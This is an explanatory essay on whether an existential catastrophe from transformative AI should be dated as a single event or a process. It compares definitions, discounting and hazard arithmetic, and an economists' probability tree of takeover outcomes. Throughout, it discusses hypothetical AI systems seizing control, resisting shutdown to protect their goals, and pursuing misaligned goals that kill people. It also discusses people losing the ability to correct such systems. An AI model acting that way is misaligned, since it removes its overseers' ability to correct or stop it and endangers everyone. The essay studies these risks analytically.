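# Whether existential catastrophe from transformative AI is a single event or a process

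## The question and the ideas needed to follow it

An existential catastrophe from artificial intelligence (AI) would be human extinction caused by AI, or some other permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. Economists, philosophers and AI safety researchers try to work out how likely this is and how much people should give up to prevent it. Many of their models divide the possible futures into a few branches, some catastrophic and some very good, and assign a probability and a value to each. Each of these models also makes an assumption about when the catastrophe happens, and researchers disagree about this. Some treat it as a single event, usually AI systems taking control. Others think it could come decades after a takeover, or build up slowly without one.

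Two imagined futures show why the date of a catastrophe might matter. In one, an AI whose goals conflict with human survival takes control of the world, and everyone dies within days. In the other, an AI takes control and runs the economy well for fifty years, and people are richer than anyone before them. Then a danger appears that they no longer have the power to avert, and everyone dies.

Both futures end in extinction, so a modeller who asks only whether humanity survives will put them in the same branch and give them the same value. Yet in one of them billions of people get fifty good years that they don't get in the other, and it would be odd to give those years no value. How much value they should have is harder to say, and explaining why takes a few definitions and some simple arithmetic.

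### The main terms

Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, defined transformative AI as AI that sets off a change at least as large as the agricultural or industrial revolution. An AI could meet this definition by speeding up science enormously, even if it lacked many human abilities. The economists Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, use a stricter definition, under which transformative AI can do every economically valuable task better than humans and so could replace human labour completely. The stricter definition suits a discussion of control because it covers managing firms, governing and commanding armies, and an AI that could not do these things could not run a world without people.

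Growiec and Prettner use "AI takeover" to mean the point after which AI systems make the most important decisions and humans can no longer interfere. This could happen without a coup. People could hand over control voluntarily and gradually, because a firm that insists on a slow human decision at every step may lose to a competitor that doesn't. An AI could also seize control, since almost any goal is easier to reach with more resources and without the risk of being switched off. Neither route requires the AI to be conscious or to hate anyone. Growiec and Prettner's equations give takeover a single date, time zero, even though the voluntary route is gradual.

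What happens next depends heavily on the AI's goals. A transformative AI is aligned if its goals are compatible with the long-run flourishing of humankind, and misaligned if they conflict with it. This definition is stricter than the everyday one for chatbots, where "alignment" often means training a model to produce fewer unwanted answers.

Good goals at the start may not be enough, so an AI may also need to be corrigible. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and Oxford introduced the term for an AI that cooperates when its creators try to correct it, even though a rational agent would by default have reasons to resist. MIRI's *New paper* (2014) gives the basic case of a shutdown button. The AI should stop when someone presses the button, and should not try to prevent or cause the press. Growiec and Prettner use the word more broadly, for an AI that revises its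 goals when new information shows them to be wrong and keeps them sound while it improves or replaces itself. The difference matters after a takeover, when by definition no human can step in and the AI has to correct itself.

The fifty-year future can happen when an AI is aligned but not corrigible. Suppose its factories emit a pollutant that seems harmless for decades and then proves deadly. A corrigible AI would change course, but one with fixed goals would carry on and nobody could stop it.

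Extinction is only one form of existential catastrophe. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2002 definition also covers outcomes that would "permanently and drastically curtail" the potential of intelligent life from Earth, such as an AI leaving humans alive but permanently powerless (Growiec and Prettner, 2025, *The Paradox of Doom*). Philosophers have not settled exactly which events qualify (Greaves, 2023, *Concepts of existential catastrophe*).

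People often summarize their view of this risk as p(doom), the probability they give to existential catastrophe from AI. This number is hard to interpret without knowing which outcome and period it covers. According to Growiec and Prettner, quoted figures typically refer to human extinction within the twenty-first century. By that definition, someone who is sure that an AI will take over in 2060 and that extinction will follow in 2110 has a p(doom) of zero. The same person, with the same beliefs, would give 100% if they counted the permanent loss of human control as doom.

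### Expected value, with and without a date

Modellers use expected value to combine good and bad futures in one total. They multiply the value of each outcome by its probability and add the results. Kasirzadeh (2024) gives a medical example in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*. If a language model gives dangerous advice 1% of the time and the average liability claim costs $500,000, the expected cost is $5,000 per consultation.

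In principle, the same method works for the future of humanity. If there is a 90% chance of a good future worth 100 units and a 10% chance of extinction worth zero, the expected value is 0.9 × 100 + 0.1 × 0 = 90. Assigning zero to extinction is a convention, which Jones (2023) also adopts in *The A.I. Dilemma*. Under this convention, survival is better than death only if life has positive value.

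That sum doesn't include the date of extinction. To include it, suppose that each year of human survival is worth one unit. Immediate extinction is then worth zero, and extinction after fifty years is worth 50. If the good future lasts 10,000 years and every year counts equally, the expected total is 9,000 with immediate extinction in the bad branch and 9,005 with delayed extinction, so the extra fifty years barely change the total. If the good future never ends, they make no difference to the comparison because, as Growiec and Prettner observe, survival for ever has infinite value, while extinction at any date leaves only a finite amount.

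Economists rarely count this way. They usually discount future welfare, giving it less weight the further off it is, partly because people are impatient and partly because they may not live to enjoy what they postpone. The *Paradox of Doom* paper reports that macroeconomic models typically use a discount rate of around 5% a year. Experiments on individuals produce an average of about 33%, with enormous variation, so the right rate is far from settled.

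At a rate of 3% a year, one unit of welfare fifty years from now has a present value of about 0.22. The effect on an endless future is dramatic. Write ρ for the discount rate. One unit a year for ever adds up to 1/ρ, which at 3% is only 33.3 units. One unit a year for T years adds up to

(1 − e^(−ρT)) / ρ

and for fifty years that comes to 25.9. More than three quarters of the value of surviving for ever now falls in the first fifty years. With a 10% chance of catastrophe, the expected total is 30.0 if extinction is immediate and 32.6 if it comes fifty years later.

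The result depends strongly on the discount rate. The table shows it for four rates between 0.2% and 5%, the range Growiec and Prettner use in their own model.

| Discount rate per year | Survival for ever | Fifty years, then extinction | Share of the full value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 500 | 47.6 | 10% |
| 1% | 100 | 39.3 | 39% |
| 3% | 33.3 | 25.9 | 78% |
| 5% | 20 | 18.4 | 92% |

So someone who barely discounts should give the two futures almost the same score, while someone who uses an ordinary macroeconomic rate should give them very different scores. At 5% a year, extinction in fifty years removes only 8% of the discounted value of humanity's future. Many people will find that absurd, but their objection is to the discount rate, since the arithmetic is simple.

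The example also makes immediate extinction look less bad than it does in the story, because it holds welfare at one unit a year, whereas people in the story's fifty-year future grow much richer. How much that wealth adds to their welfare depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer.

### Hazard and survival

Nobody would know the date of extinction in advance, so a model that spreads the danger over time is more realistic than the simple example in which extinction is certain in year fifty. Such a model uses a hazard rate, which is the chance per unit of time that extinction occurs, given that it has not occurred yet. A modeller can use the hazard rate to calculate the survival probability, which is the chance that humanity is still alive at a given time.

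Jones uses a hazard of 1% a year as an illustration, and says plainly that the figure is made up. Over forty years it gives a survival probability of e^(−0.01 × 40), or about 0.67. Simply adding up forty chances of 1% would suggest 60%, which is too low, because each year's 1% applies only if humanity has made it through all the years before. When the hazard changes over time, the same idea holds, with the sum of the hazards so far taking the place of 0.01 × 40. Growiec and Prettner write this as

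M(t) = exp(−∫₀ᵗ m(s) ds)

where m is the hazard rate and M(t) is the probability of surviving until time t. If the hazard stays constant for ever, extinction is certain in the end, and the expected time until it happens is 1/m. For a hazard of 1% that is 100 years.

A constant hazard has the same effect on the total as a higher discount rate. Both make later years count for less, discounting because people care less about them and the hazard because people may not be there. At a discount rate of 3% and a hazard of 1%, one unit a year is worth 1/0.04, or 25 units. That is slightly less than the 25.9 units from certain extinction after fifty years, even though humanity can expect to last twice as long. Expected lifespan alone is a poor guide to the total because the hazard starts at once and threatens the early years, which discounting makes most valuable.

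Hazard rates can also describe the two futures described at the beginning. In the future where the misaligned AI kills everyone within days, all the hazard falls at takeover. In the fifty-year future, the hazard stays at zero for fifty years and then jumps. A third possibility is that the hazard rises each year as side effects of growth accumulate, in which case there may be no date when it suddenly jumps.

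But a model can include a hazard rate without following events through time. Jones's simple model gives the hazard as a yearly figure, yet all the growth and danger arrive "immediately rather than over time", and the survivors then have constant consumption forever. The forty "years" measure how intensively people use AI, not how long they live under threat.

### Who asks, and what they are asking

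Growth economists took up the subject because AI might produce both extraordinary wealth and extinction. *At what point do we decide AI's risks outweigh its promise?*, an article from the Stanford economics institute SIEPR, describes Jones weighing growth of 10% a year against a 1% yearly chance that AI ends the world. Growth at that rate would multiply incomes more than fifty-fold in forty years. The date of a catastrophe matters to economists because it determines how much of that growth people get to enjoy.

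Philosophers of existential risk care about this question because many of them hold that even a tiny reduction in the probability of existential catastrophe could be worth a great deal, as Greaves explains, and a claim that strong needs a clear account of what the catastrophe is. AI safety researchers mostly want to know how long it remains possible to prevent one, because a safeguard such as a shutdown button is useful only while someone can still use it.

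"Is it an event or a process?" covers three separate questions. The first is when people should say that the catastrophe has happened, which is a matter of definition. The second is what causes it. Kasirzadeh contrasts a decisive pathway, in which one abrupt, large event causes the catastrophe, with an accumulative pathway, in which many smaller harms weaken society until some trigger brings about a collapse it can't recover from. The third is how to represent the catastrophe in a calculation. A model could contain a single probability of catastrophe, a catastrophe with a date, or a hazard that runs through time.

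An answer to one of these doesn't settle the others. In the fifty-year future, someone who defines catastrophe as the loss of humanity's potential could reasonably date it to the takeover, if nobody could have prevented the ending from then on. Someone who means extinction will date it fifty years later. They can still agree completely about the cause, whether that was a single flaw in the AI's goals or decades of slow poisoning. Whichever date they choose, the people alive in those fifty years had good lives, and their welfare belongs in the total. A modeller who enters zero for everything after the takeover, because that is when they date the catastrophe, wrongly leaves that welfare out.

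## Deciding when a catastrophe has happened

An existential catastrophe can arguably happen long before the deaths, which are the simplest way to date it. *Existential Risk and Existential Hope* (Cotton-Barratt and Ord, 2015) gives an example. A totalitarian regime takes control of the Earth, uses mass surveillance to prevent any rebellion, and rules for thousands of years. Then a supervolcano throws up so much ash that farming fails for decades, and nobody survives. It makes more sense to date the catastrophe to the start of the regime, because the regime had done most of the damage long before the eruption. Once it was permanent, something was eventually going to kill everyone.

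Extinction is also too broad a test, because humanity will eventually die out, at the latest when the universe runs out of usable energy. Greaves therefore counts only premature extinction. She adds that the end of *Homo sapiens* need not be a disaster if successors with equally good lives take its place. Even an AI without feelings could replace humans without causing an existential catastrophe, if it went on to create many beings with good lives. Whether the death of the last human is a catastrophe therefore depends on what would have happened otherwise, which the other definitions all try to measure in some way.

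### Losing potential

*Existential Risks* (Bostrom, 2002) includes both extinction and the loss of potential in its definition, and divides the possible disasters into four classes. Only a "bang", in which intelligent life dies out in an accident or attack, has to be fairly sudden. In a "crunch", human life continues but never develops into a more advanced, posthuman form. In a "shriek", a posthuman world arises but contains only a narrow part of what would have been possible and desirable. In a "whimper", the slowest of the four, a posthuman civilization changes gradually but irrevocably until the things people value have disappeared or nearly so.

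A whimper could take a very long time, but Bostrom thought it might matter for policy now. In one of his examples, colonizers race to settle space, and those that spend everything on further expansion crowd out the rest. It may be impossible to stop such a race once it starts, so the only practical way to avoid the outcome could be to keep the race from starting. The decisive choice might then come ages before anyone suffers from the outcome.

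Bostrom's definition also requires the loss to be permanent. A Nazi-style empire that ruled for ten years would be horrible, but he would not call it an existential catastrophe, because humanity could recover. The same empire would qualify if it lasted forever, but people living through its first year could not be certain whether it would.

Toby Ord's book *The Precipice* (2020) defines existential catastrophe more briefly, as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. In a passage that Kasirzadeh quotes, Ord insists on a "single decisive event" and rules out "any combination of events that is bad in sum". He calls an existential catastrophe "the point where we failed". Kasirzadeh reads this as endorsing the decisive pathway.

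It would be a mistake to read "decisive" as "sudden", though, because Ord allows for catastrophes whose effects come much later.

 

Convergence Analysis' *Clarifying existential risks and existential catastrophes* quotes Ord's *The Precipice* on climate change. Emissions this century could make a much later disaster almost certain, and Ord would date the catastrophe to the century of the emissions. His probabilities for the next hundred years follow the same rule, so they include any delayed catastrophe whose point of no return falls within that period. Under this rule, someone who expects an AI takeover in 2060 to make extinction in 2110 unavoidable should count it as a catastrophe of this century, even though the deaths would occur in the next.

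The decisive moment may not look bad. Ord's examples include a world that irrevocably gives up further technological progress, which could be a comfortable place to live. He compares this to parents deciding not to educate their child, which causes no suffering at the time but may do lasting damage. He leaves the threshold for catastrophe vague, requiring only that the greater part of humanity's potential is gone and very little remains.

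Potential is harder to define. Greaves shows that one natural definition, the value of the best future still possible, works poorly. If a global dictatorship will almost certainly last until humanity dies out, but has a 1% chance of being overthrown, the best possible future is as good as it was before, so humanity has lost no potential by this definition. Ord also considered measuring potential by how well things would go if humanity followed its best course of action. Greaves objects that people fear many catastrophe scenarios precisely because they don't expect humanity to follow that course. She concludes that potential must take account of how likely the good futures are, and that it then amounts to expected value.

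### Losing expected value

Cotton-Barratt and Ord define an existential catastrophe as an event that causes the loss of a large fraction of expected value. Suppose a free future is worth 100 units and permanent dictatorship is worth nothing. If a dictatorship takes over and the chance of escaping it is 1%, the expected value falls from 100 to 1. If the regime later closes off the escape route, the expected value falls from 1 to 0. Cotton-Barratt and Ord count this as another existential catastrophe, even though it removes only one unit, because they measure each loss against the expected value just before it.

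If people do escape the dictatorship, the expected value of the future rises sharply again. Cotton-Barratt and Ord call this an existential eucatastrophe, borrowing J.R.R. Tolkien's word for the sudden happy turn in a fairy tale. The dictatorship was still a catastrophe when it began, even though its effects turned out to be temporary.

An event can destroy most expected value even if the world later recovers, though this can be hard to accept with hindsight. In an online discussion of *Existential Risk and Existential Hope*, one reader suggested the ancient eruption of the Toba supervolcano, which about 1,000 breeding pairs of humans survived, as a past near-catastrophe. Someone replied that, judging by the world today, it isn't obvious that the eruption destroyed most expected value. But the world today shows only how things turned out. If the survivors had a poor chance of recovering,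 most of the expected value was lost at the time, and humanity recovered by luck.

Greaves considers a definition based on outcomes, under which an event is an existential catastrophe if it actually causes the loss of a large fraction of the future's value. One drawback is that nobody could be sure whether a new dictatorship was an existential catastrophe while any chance of recovery remained. Another is that trivial acts could qualify. Helping a stranger across the road slightly changes who meets whom and which children are born, and a century later one of those children might found a permanent tyranny.

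Greaves points out that if we exclude the road-crossing because nothing terrible happened in the event itself, we must exclude the standard examples too. Most of what humanity loses by dying out early is the future it would have had, and that loss lies outside the event.

She prefers a definition based on expected value, with a requirement that the loss be permanent. Without that requirement, a sadist who created an astronomical number of tortured people, all of them dead by 2200, could cause an existential catastrophe even if life then returned to normal. Her test for an event C, leaving permanence aside, is

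E[V] − E[V if C] > α × (E[V] − E[V if X])

where V is value, X is immediate but painless extinction, and α is the fraction that counts as large. Greaves suggests that 90% would do for α, but that 50% would also be reasonable. If extinction is worth zero, the test becomes simple: an event is a catastrophe if it leaves less than 10%, or less than half, of the expected value.

The phrase "if C" needs care because an event can be evidence of a catastrophe without causing one. Greaves imagines a dictatorship that has used AI to make itself permanent, while everyone outside its inner circle still hopes to overthrow it. Suppose these people give permanence a 10% probability, so that their expected value is 90. If they then discover that the dictatorship is permanent and simply update on that, the expected value drops to zero, and the discovery looks like a catastrophe.

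Greaves would rather say that the catastrophe happened when the dictatorship took over. She therefore evaluates the discovery by what it would cause, a method called counterfactual imaging. Finding out about the dictatorship doesn't help make it permanent, so supposing that the discovery happens leaves the probability of permanence at 10% and the expected value at 90. Of the two events, only the takeover passes her test for a catastrophe.

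### The point of no return

Kokotajlo argues in *The date of AI Takeover is not the day the AI takes over* that people who want to prevent a catastrophe should plan around the day when they lose the ability to reduce the risk significantly. This could come years before an AI controls anything. For instance, someone who spends ten years training for a career in AI safety may finish before the takeover and still be too late to help.

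Kokotajlo gives three examples in which the eventual conquest might take years, but people can already do little about it. In the first, a very capable AI is still confined, but nobody knows how to align it and competitors are about to release their own. In the second, much weaker AIs have spread through the economy and earn so much money that too little political support remains for slowing down. The third needs only AI that is good at persuasion, which makes public debate so tribal that nobody can convince governments and AI developers to take the danger seriously.

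Critics of the post replied that a point of no return depends on the means of intervening, so it makes no sense to ask for one without specifying those means. One of them compared it to catching a falling ball. A ball falling from rest speeds up by 9.8 metres per second every second, so a net that can stop it only below 10 metres per second has to catch it within about one second. A net that works up to twice that speed allows about two seconds.

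The same critic doubted that influence over AI disappears on any particular day. In the critic's view, people lose a little of it whenever a company starts up or a researcher works on something else, and a pessimist could trace the losses back for decades. Kokotajlo allows that the loss of control may be gradual and may already have begun.

The date assigned to a gradual catastrophe can depend heavily on the cut-off. Suppose people's influence over the outcome halves every five years, so that it never reaches zero. If "too late" means having a tenth of today's influence, it comes after about 17 years, and if it means having a hundredth, it comes after about 33. Nothing about the process itself makes one of these dates more correct than the other.

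The critics are right that any single date is an approximation, but Kokotajlo's practical advice still holds. If influence shrinks before the takeover, a plan that produces results on the day of the takeover produces them too late. Planners can see this without knowing exactly how fast influence declines.

### One future with four dates

Barrett and Baum (2016), in *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe*, distinguish an AI gaining control from an AI causing harm. They use a fault tree, a diagram showing which combinations of failures lead to an accident. In their tree, catastrophe requires an AI to gain a decisive advantage over humanity and also act unsafely. They assume that the AI's dominance is not a catastrophe in itself. They admit that this is contestable, but adopt it as a starting point because much of the discussion of superintelligence effectively makes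 the same assumption.

Different definitions can date the same catastrophe decades apart, as this invented timeline shows. In 2040 the last realistic chance to prevent an AI takeover passes. In 2045 the takeover happens. The AI can still correct its own goals until 2055, when it redesigns itself and makes them permanent, including a flaw that causes it to ignore a slowly accumulating pollutant. In 2095 the pollutant kills everyone.

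Suppose a long and good future is worth 100 units, and this one is worth 5 because of the decades people enjoy before they die. Before 2040, the chance of the good future is 80%, which gives an expected value of 0.8 × 100 + 0.2 × 5 = 81. Once the takeover is unavoidable, the chance falls to 60%, since the good future now depends on whether the AI's goals stay sound. The totals below include the years people have already lived.

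| Year | Event | Expected value afterwards | Fall at this step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2040 | Point of no return | 62 | 23% |
| 2045 | Takeover | 62 | none |
| 2055 | Goals fixed | 5 | 92% |
| 2095 | Deaths | 5 | none |

Neither the takeover nor the deaths change anything in this calculation, because both were already certain. Three quarters of the total loss comes in 2055, on a day when people may notice nothing unusual.

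| Definition | Date of the catastrophe | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction | 2095 | Everyone dies |
| Loss of potential (Bostrom, Ord) | 2055 | A good future was still likely until then |
| Loss of expected value (Cotton-Barratt and Ord) | 2055 | 92% of the remaining value goes |
| Greaves, judged from 2039 | 2055 and 2095 | Either event, if supposed to happen, cuts 81 to about 5 |
| Point of no return (Kokotajlo) | 2040 | People lose their last real influence |
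| Harm after dominance (Barrett and Baum) | 2095 | The AI's actions cause the deaths |

None of these definitions dates the catastrophe to 2045, the year of the takeover. To choose that date, someone would have to reject Barrett and Baum's assumption and hold that humanity's loss of control over its future is itself a disaster. That view is reasonable, but it is a claim about what is valuable, and anyone who holds it should also value the years after 2045 less.

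Greaves's definition gives two dates because it applies to each event separately, relative to what people knew beforehand. Viewed from 2039, both the flawed redesign and the deaths would greatly reduce the expected value of the future. For someone in 2094 who already knows the deaths are coming, the deaths don't reduce it further, so they don't meet the definition.

Ord's date is less certain than it looks in the table. Humanity keeps its potential until 2055, but no human does anything wrong in that year. If the catastrophe is "the point where we failed", 2040 is a strong candidate, since it was the last year in which people could have acted. Kokotajlo quotes an interview in which Ord recommends focusing on the time of action, which also supports the earlier date.

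The dates 2040 and 2055 differ because people lose influence over the outcome before they lose its expected value. In 2040 they can no longer affect the outcome, but it is still more likely to be good than bad. If the AI had been flawed and unable to correct itself from the start, the expected value would have fallen to 5 in 2040, and the two dates would have been the same.

### Five losses of 30%

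The expected-value definition works well for this timeline because one step is so much worse than the others. It works less well when the future gets worse in stages. Suppose people make five decisions to hand parts of public life to AI systems, and each decision reduces the expected value of the future by 30%. Starting from 100, the value falls to 70, 49, 34, 24 and then 17. Humanity has lost about 83% of the value, but no single decision reaches a threshold of 50%, let alone 90%.

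On Ord's account, this example may not count as an existential catastrophe, because he excludes combinations of events that are bad only when taken together. That is awkward for him, since most of humanity's potential is gone. The example fits his definition, which requires the destruction of potential, but not his explanation of "catastrophe", which requires a decisive moment.

One fix, a version of which Greaves discusses, is to compare two dates instead of testing a single event. A catastrophe occurs between the two dates if the expected value falls by a large enough fraction over that interval. With a threshold of 50%, any two consecutive decisions are enough, because together they remove 51% of the expected value. With a threshold of 90%, all five decisions are too few, and it would take seven.

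The interval version counts the slow loss as a catastrophe but doesn't give it a single date. With the lower threshold, the first and second decisions together form a catastrophe, and so do the second and third. The catastrophe could be dated to when the total loss since the beginning passes 50%, which happens at the second decision. But that decision removed 21 units, while the first removed 30. The second brings the total past 50% only because of the earlier loss, so it would be strange to attribute the whole catastrophe to it.

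Five falls in a row would also be odd, because an expected value already accounts for the losses that people foresee. If everyone had known from the beginning that all five decisions were coming, the expected value would have been 17 all along. Each decision must therefore have been at least partly a surprise. If a 30% rise was as likely as a 30% fall each time, the chance of five falls in a row was 1 in 32, or about 3%.

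### Inevitable outcomes and different evidence

An outcome that was always going to happen is hard to date by a drop in expected value. If the laws of physics are deterministic, the state of the world in the distant past fixed everything that has happened since. The objective probability of the actual future has then always been 100%, as Greaves notes, and no event has ever changed the expected value. Cotton-Barratt and Ord had objective probabilities in mind, so if determinism is true, no event would count as a catastrophe under their definition.

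Even in a deterministic world, a fair coin arguably has a 50% chance of landing heads, because the probability belongs to a description of the coin that leaves out the exact movements of its atoms. In a similar sense, President Kennedy put the chance of all-out nuclear war during the Cuban Missile Crisis at between one in three and even. Greaves thinks a definition of existential catastrophe could use chances like these, but someone would have to decide which details to leave out. For example, a flawed redesign of an AI in 2055 might be certain given a description of the world in 2040 that includes the AI's exact design, but only 40% likely given a description in terms of companies and governments. The catastrophe would then date from 2040 under the first description and from 2055 under the second, although the same things happen in both.

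Greaves prefers evidential probabilities, the ones that a given body of evidence supports. These can fall between 0 and 1 even when the outcome is already determined, so an inevitable catastrophe can still have a date. But a problem arises once people know about it. If a permanent dictatorship began in 2010 and everyone has known about it ever since, then by 2023 it is part of the evidence, and supposing that it happened doesn't change the probabilities. A possible answer is to use the evidence from before the dictatorship began, or from before anything made it certain. This works well for a surprise, but it gives no date for a disaster that people have foreseen for as long as they have had any evidence about it.

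Evidence also differs between people. Before the first atomic bomb test, some people worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. This was physically impossible, so there was no risk by objective probabilities. Bostrom still counts it as an existential risk at the time, because people have to act on the probabilities they have.

An AI takeover could make such differences much larger. Suppose that in 2055 the AI has measurements showing that the pollutant will be deadly, while people believe it is harmless. Given the AI's evidence, making its goals permanent destroys nearly all the remaining value and is an existential catastrophe, but people would see only a technical change with little effect on their future. Greaves accepts that the verdict depends on the evaluator and does not try to settle who that should be. One could use the evidence available to humanity as a whole, but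 then the event that dooms everyone would not count as a catastrophe until somebody found out that the pollutant is deadly.

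## Dividing the future into branches

After defining existential catastrophe, a modeller still has to say which futures contain one. A common method is to draw a tree of questions, where each answer leads to another question or to an outcome, and to give every answer a probability. The choice of questions matters because futures on the same branch usually get the same value, and the calculation omits any future that has no branch.

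### Four questions and five ends

Growiec and Prettner first ask whether transformative AI arrives within a period chosen in advance, which it does with probability p₁. If it doesn't, growth rises slightly or moderately and AI poses no existential risk, an outcome they call "more of the same".

If transformative AI arrives, it takes over with probability p₂. Without a takeover, growth is faster than in a world that never gets transformative AI, because more capable AI has more uses. But people still make the important decisions, and make them slowly, so growth doesn't explode. Here too the two economists assume that AI poses no existential risk.

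After a takeover, the outcome depends on the AI's goals. With probability p₃ the AI is misaligned, and people die out because it uses the energy and materials they need. Otherwise its goals start out good, but with probability p₄ it can't correct them when circumstances change, and some side effect that was harmless at first eventually kills everyone or leaves them permanently powerless. If it can correct them, people get the post-scarcity future.

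The probability of reaching any end of the tree is the product of the probabilities along the way.

| Outcome | Probability | Growth | Catastrophe from AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| No transformative AI | 1 − p₁ | Much as before | None |
| Transformative AI without a takeover | p₁(1 − p₂) | Faster | None |
| Takeover by a misaligned AI | p₁p₂p₃ | None that people enjoy | At takeover |
| Takeover by an aligned, non-corrigible AI | p₁p₂(1 − p₃)p₄ | Explosive until the catastrophe | Delayed |
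| Takeover by an aligned, corrigible AI | p₁p₂(1 − p₃)(1 − p₄) | Explosive | None |

These five probabilities add up to one, since each junction divides whatever probability reaches it between two answers. Two of the ends are catastrophic. No future can reach both, so their probabilities add:

p(doom) = p₁p₂p₃ + p₁p₂(1 − p₃)p₄

The first term is the probability of catastrophe at takeover, and the second is the probability of delayed catastrophe. The second includes the factor (1 − p₃) because only an AI that started out aligned can fail in that way. The formula also equals p₁p₂[1 − (1 − p₃)(1 − p₄)], the probability of a takeover multiplied by the probability that the AI is not both aligned and corrigible.

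To multiply the four probabilities, each must be conditional on the answers to the earlier questions, but the questions don't have to be independent. For example, p₃ is the probability of misalignment among AIs that have taken over. It could be much higher than the probability for advanced AIs in general, because an AI whose goals conflict with human goals has an extra reason to stop people from interfering. A forecast about AI systems in general could therefore be too low to use as p₃.

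The dates in the table are less secure than the probabilities. The last two junctions sort AIs by what is wrong with their goals, and the dates rest on a further assumption that Growiec and Prettner make in their main calculations, that a misaligned AI kills everyone at once. Elsewhere in the paper they describe a misaligned AI that puts no value on something people need, such as oxygen, but lacks the technology to stop providing it. People survive until the AI discovers that technology, which could take decades. The probability of this delayed catastrophe still belongs to the first term.

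The tree also assumes that every non-corrigible AI ends in doom, although the side effect that the AI couldn't respond to might, by luck, never occur. The formula is therefore right only if p₄ is the probability that the AI is non-corrigible and that this eventually proves fatal. The tree also ignores corrigibility in a misaligned AI, although a corrigible AI that started only slightly misaligned might correct itself before it did fatal damage.

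The formula also requires a time horizon, as Growiec and Prettner point out, and p₄ must exclude any delayed catastrophe beyond it.

### Coarser and finer divisions

Jones uses a much simpler division. In his second model, adopting AI carries a one-time risk δ that every human dies immediately, and otherwise consumption grows quickly for ever. The larger tree reduces to this model if transformative AI is certain to arrive and take over and can never be non-corrigible, in which case δ equals p₃. Jones divides the good branch further, into growth of 10% a year and an instant jump to infinite consumption, each with and without medical advances that halve the yearly death rate.

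Jones also treats not using AI as a choice, and compares it with the gamble of using it. In the larger tree, a world without transformative AI has a probability, 1 − p₁, which covers both failing to invent it and deciding not to build it. That suits a forecaster, but a government deciding whether to allow the technology can't treat its own decision as a matter of chance. In their calculations, Growiec and Prettner, like Jones, compare a world that develops transformative AI with one that doesn't.

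Other economists divide the future by growth. *Advances in AI will boost productivity, living standards over time*, a June 2025 article by Wynne and Derr for the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas, charts four paths for US output per person up to 2050. The first continues the historical trend of about 1.9% growth a year. The second raises growth by 0.3 percentage points a year for a decade, which would make people about 3% richer than the trend would. The other two are human extinction and a benign singularity, in which machines can produce everything and scarcity ends. Wynne and Derr saw little evidence for putting much weight on either of these extremes and thought the second path more reasonable.

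Moneywise's *Viral Dallas Fed chart shows 3 possible AI futures* describes the extinction line as collapsing to zero, though output per person is strictly undefined when there are no people. More seriously, the chart can't show a delayed catastrophe. If an AI took over in 2045, ran the economy well and let everyone die in 2095, the world would follow the benign line to the edge of the chart.

The view that AI will bring only modest growth is compatible with both of the tree's outcomes without a takeover. The tree gives those outcomes different growth rates, but the paper's calculations use 1.75% a year for any world without a takeover, so the difference doesn't affect the results. A forecast of modest growth also doesn't show that AI is safe unless slower growth means less danger. Andersson Lipcsey (2023), in *The Transformative Effects of AI on International Economics*, reviewed standard,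 explosive and stagnant growth scenarios and found that economists had said little about existential catastrophe. In the usual growth models, better automation can only be beneficial, so they don't include a branch for catastrophe.

*Five Worlds of AI (a joint post with Boaz Barak)*, by Aaronson and Barak, describes five worlds: AI-Fizzle, Futurama, AI-Dystopia, Singularia and Paperclipalypse. Civilization continues in a recognizable form in Futurama and AI-Dystopia, but not in Singularia or Paperclipalypse. AI-Dystopia is thus a bad outcome that looks fairly ordinary. Growiec and Prettner's tree has no such outcome, because things go badly wrong in it only after a takeover. Aaronson and Barak also say that humanity could move from one world to another. An AI that brought fifty good years and then extinction would take people from Singularia to something like Paperclipalypse, so a modeller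 would need to know whether a "world" describes a period or the whole future.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) focuses on distinguishing between bad outcomes. It defines extinction as the state in which no living member of *Homo sapiens* remains. In an irreversible collapse, some people survive but have permanently lost the capacity to maintain or rebuild a viable civilization. In permanent disempowerment, people lose meaningful influence over civilization's direction and any realistic way of regaining it, though they may remain healthy and prosperous.

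These endpoints can overlap, so their probabilities don't simply add. An AI that nobody can stop might disempower people permanently in 2045 and let them die out in 2095. Suppose a modeller gives permanent disempowerment a probability of 10%, extinction 6%, and both 4%. The chance of at least one is 12%, because adding the first two figures counts the futures with both outcomes twice.

Sienicki and Sienicki also separate a civilization-scale catastrophe from the permanent outcome that may follow it. Write C for the catastrophe, E for reaching any of the three endpoints, and Q for the probability that humanity avoids them all once the catastrophe has happened. Then

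P(E) = P(C) × (1 − Q) + P(E without C)

If a catastrophe has a 20% chance of happening and humanity would avoid a permanent loss in nine cases out of ten, the first term is 2%. A 3% chance of losing control gradually, without a catastrophe, would then contribute more than the catastrophes. Sienicki and Sienicki warn against dropping the term for gradual loss without explicitly assuming that it is zero. They give no numbers themselves, and they don't claim that their diagram covers every outcome. But Q is a useful addition, because the larger tree has no branch on which people suffer a disaster and recover.

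### Growth without a takeover

The only route to explosive growth in Growiec and Prettner's tree runs through a takeover. Their reasoning starts from production. Let K be the stock of machines and computers, N the number of people, h their average skill and A the level of technology. While some essential thinking still needs people, output is roughly

Y = F(αK, γAhN)

where α and γ are constants and F combines two inputs that each need the other. Adding machines soon stops helping much, because there aren't enough people to direct them. If software can do all the thinking, human work drops out of the equation and output becomes roughly a constant multiplied by K. The economy can then grow as fast as it accumulates machines, perhaps 20–30% a year. Output that grows at 1.75% a year takes about forty years to double. At 30% it takes less than three.

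Production depends on tasks such as managing firms, governing countries and commanding armies. According to the argument, people slow down the rest of production as long as they do these tasks, so full automation must include them. Once AI makes those decisions, it has taken over.

The last step is doubtful, because AI could make decisions without being beyond human interference. Shareholders don't approve every purchase a company makes, but they can replace the managers. Sienicki and Sienicki similarly argue that people can have meaningful influence over AI without supervising every action, provided they can still change the objectives and the rules. An economy could run at machine speed while people reviewed its goals once a year and kept the power to stop it. That economy would grow explosively without a takeover by the paper's own definition.

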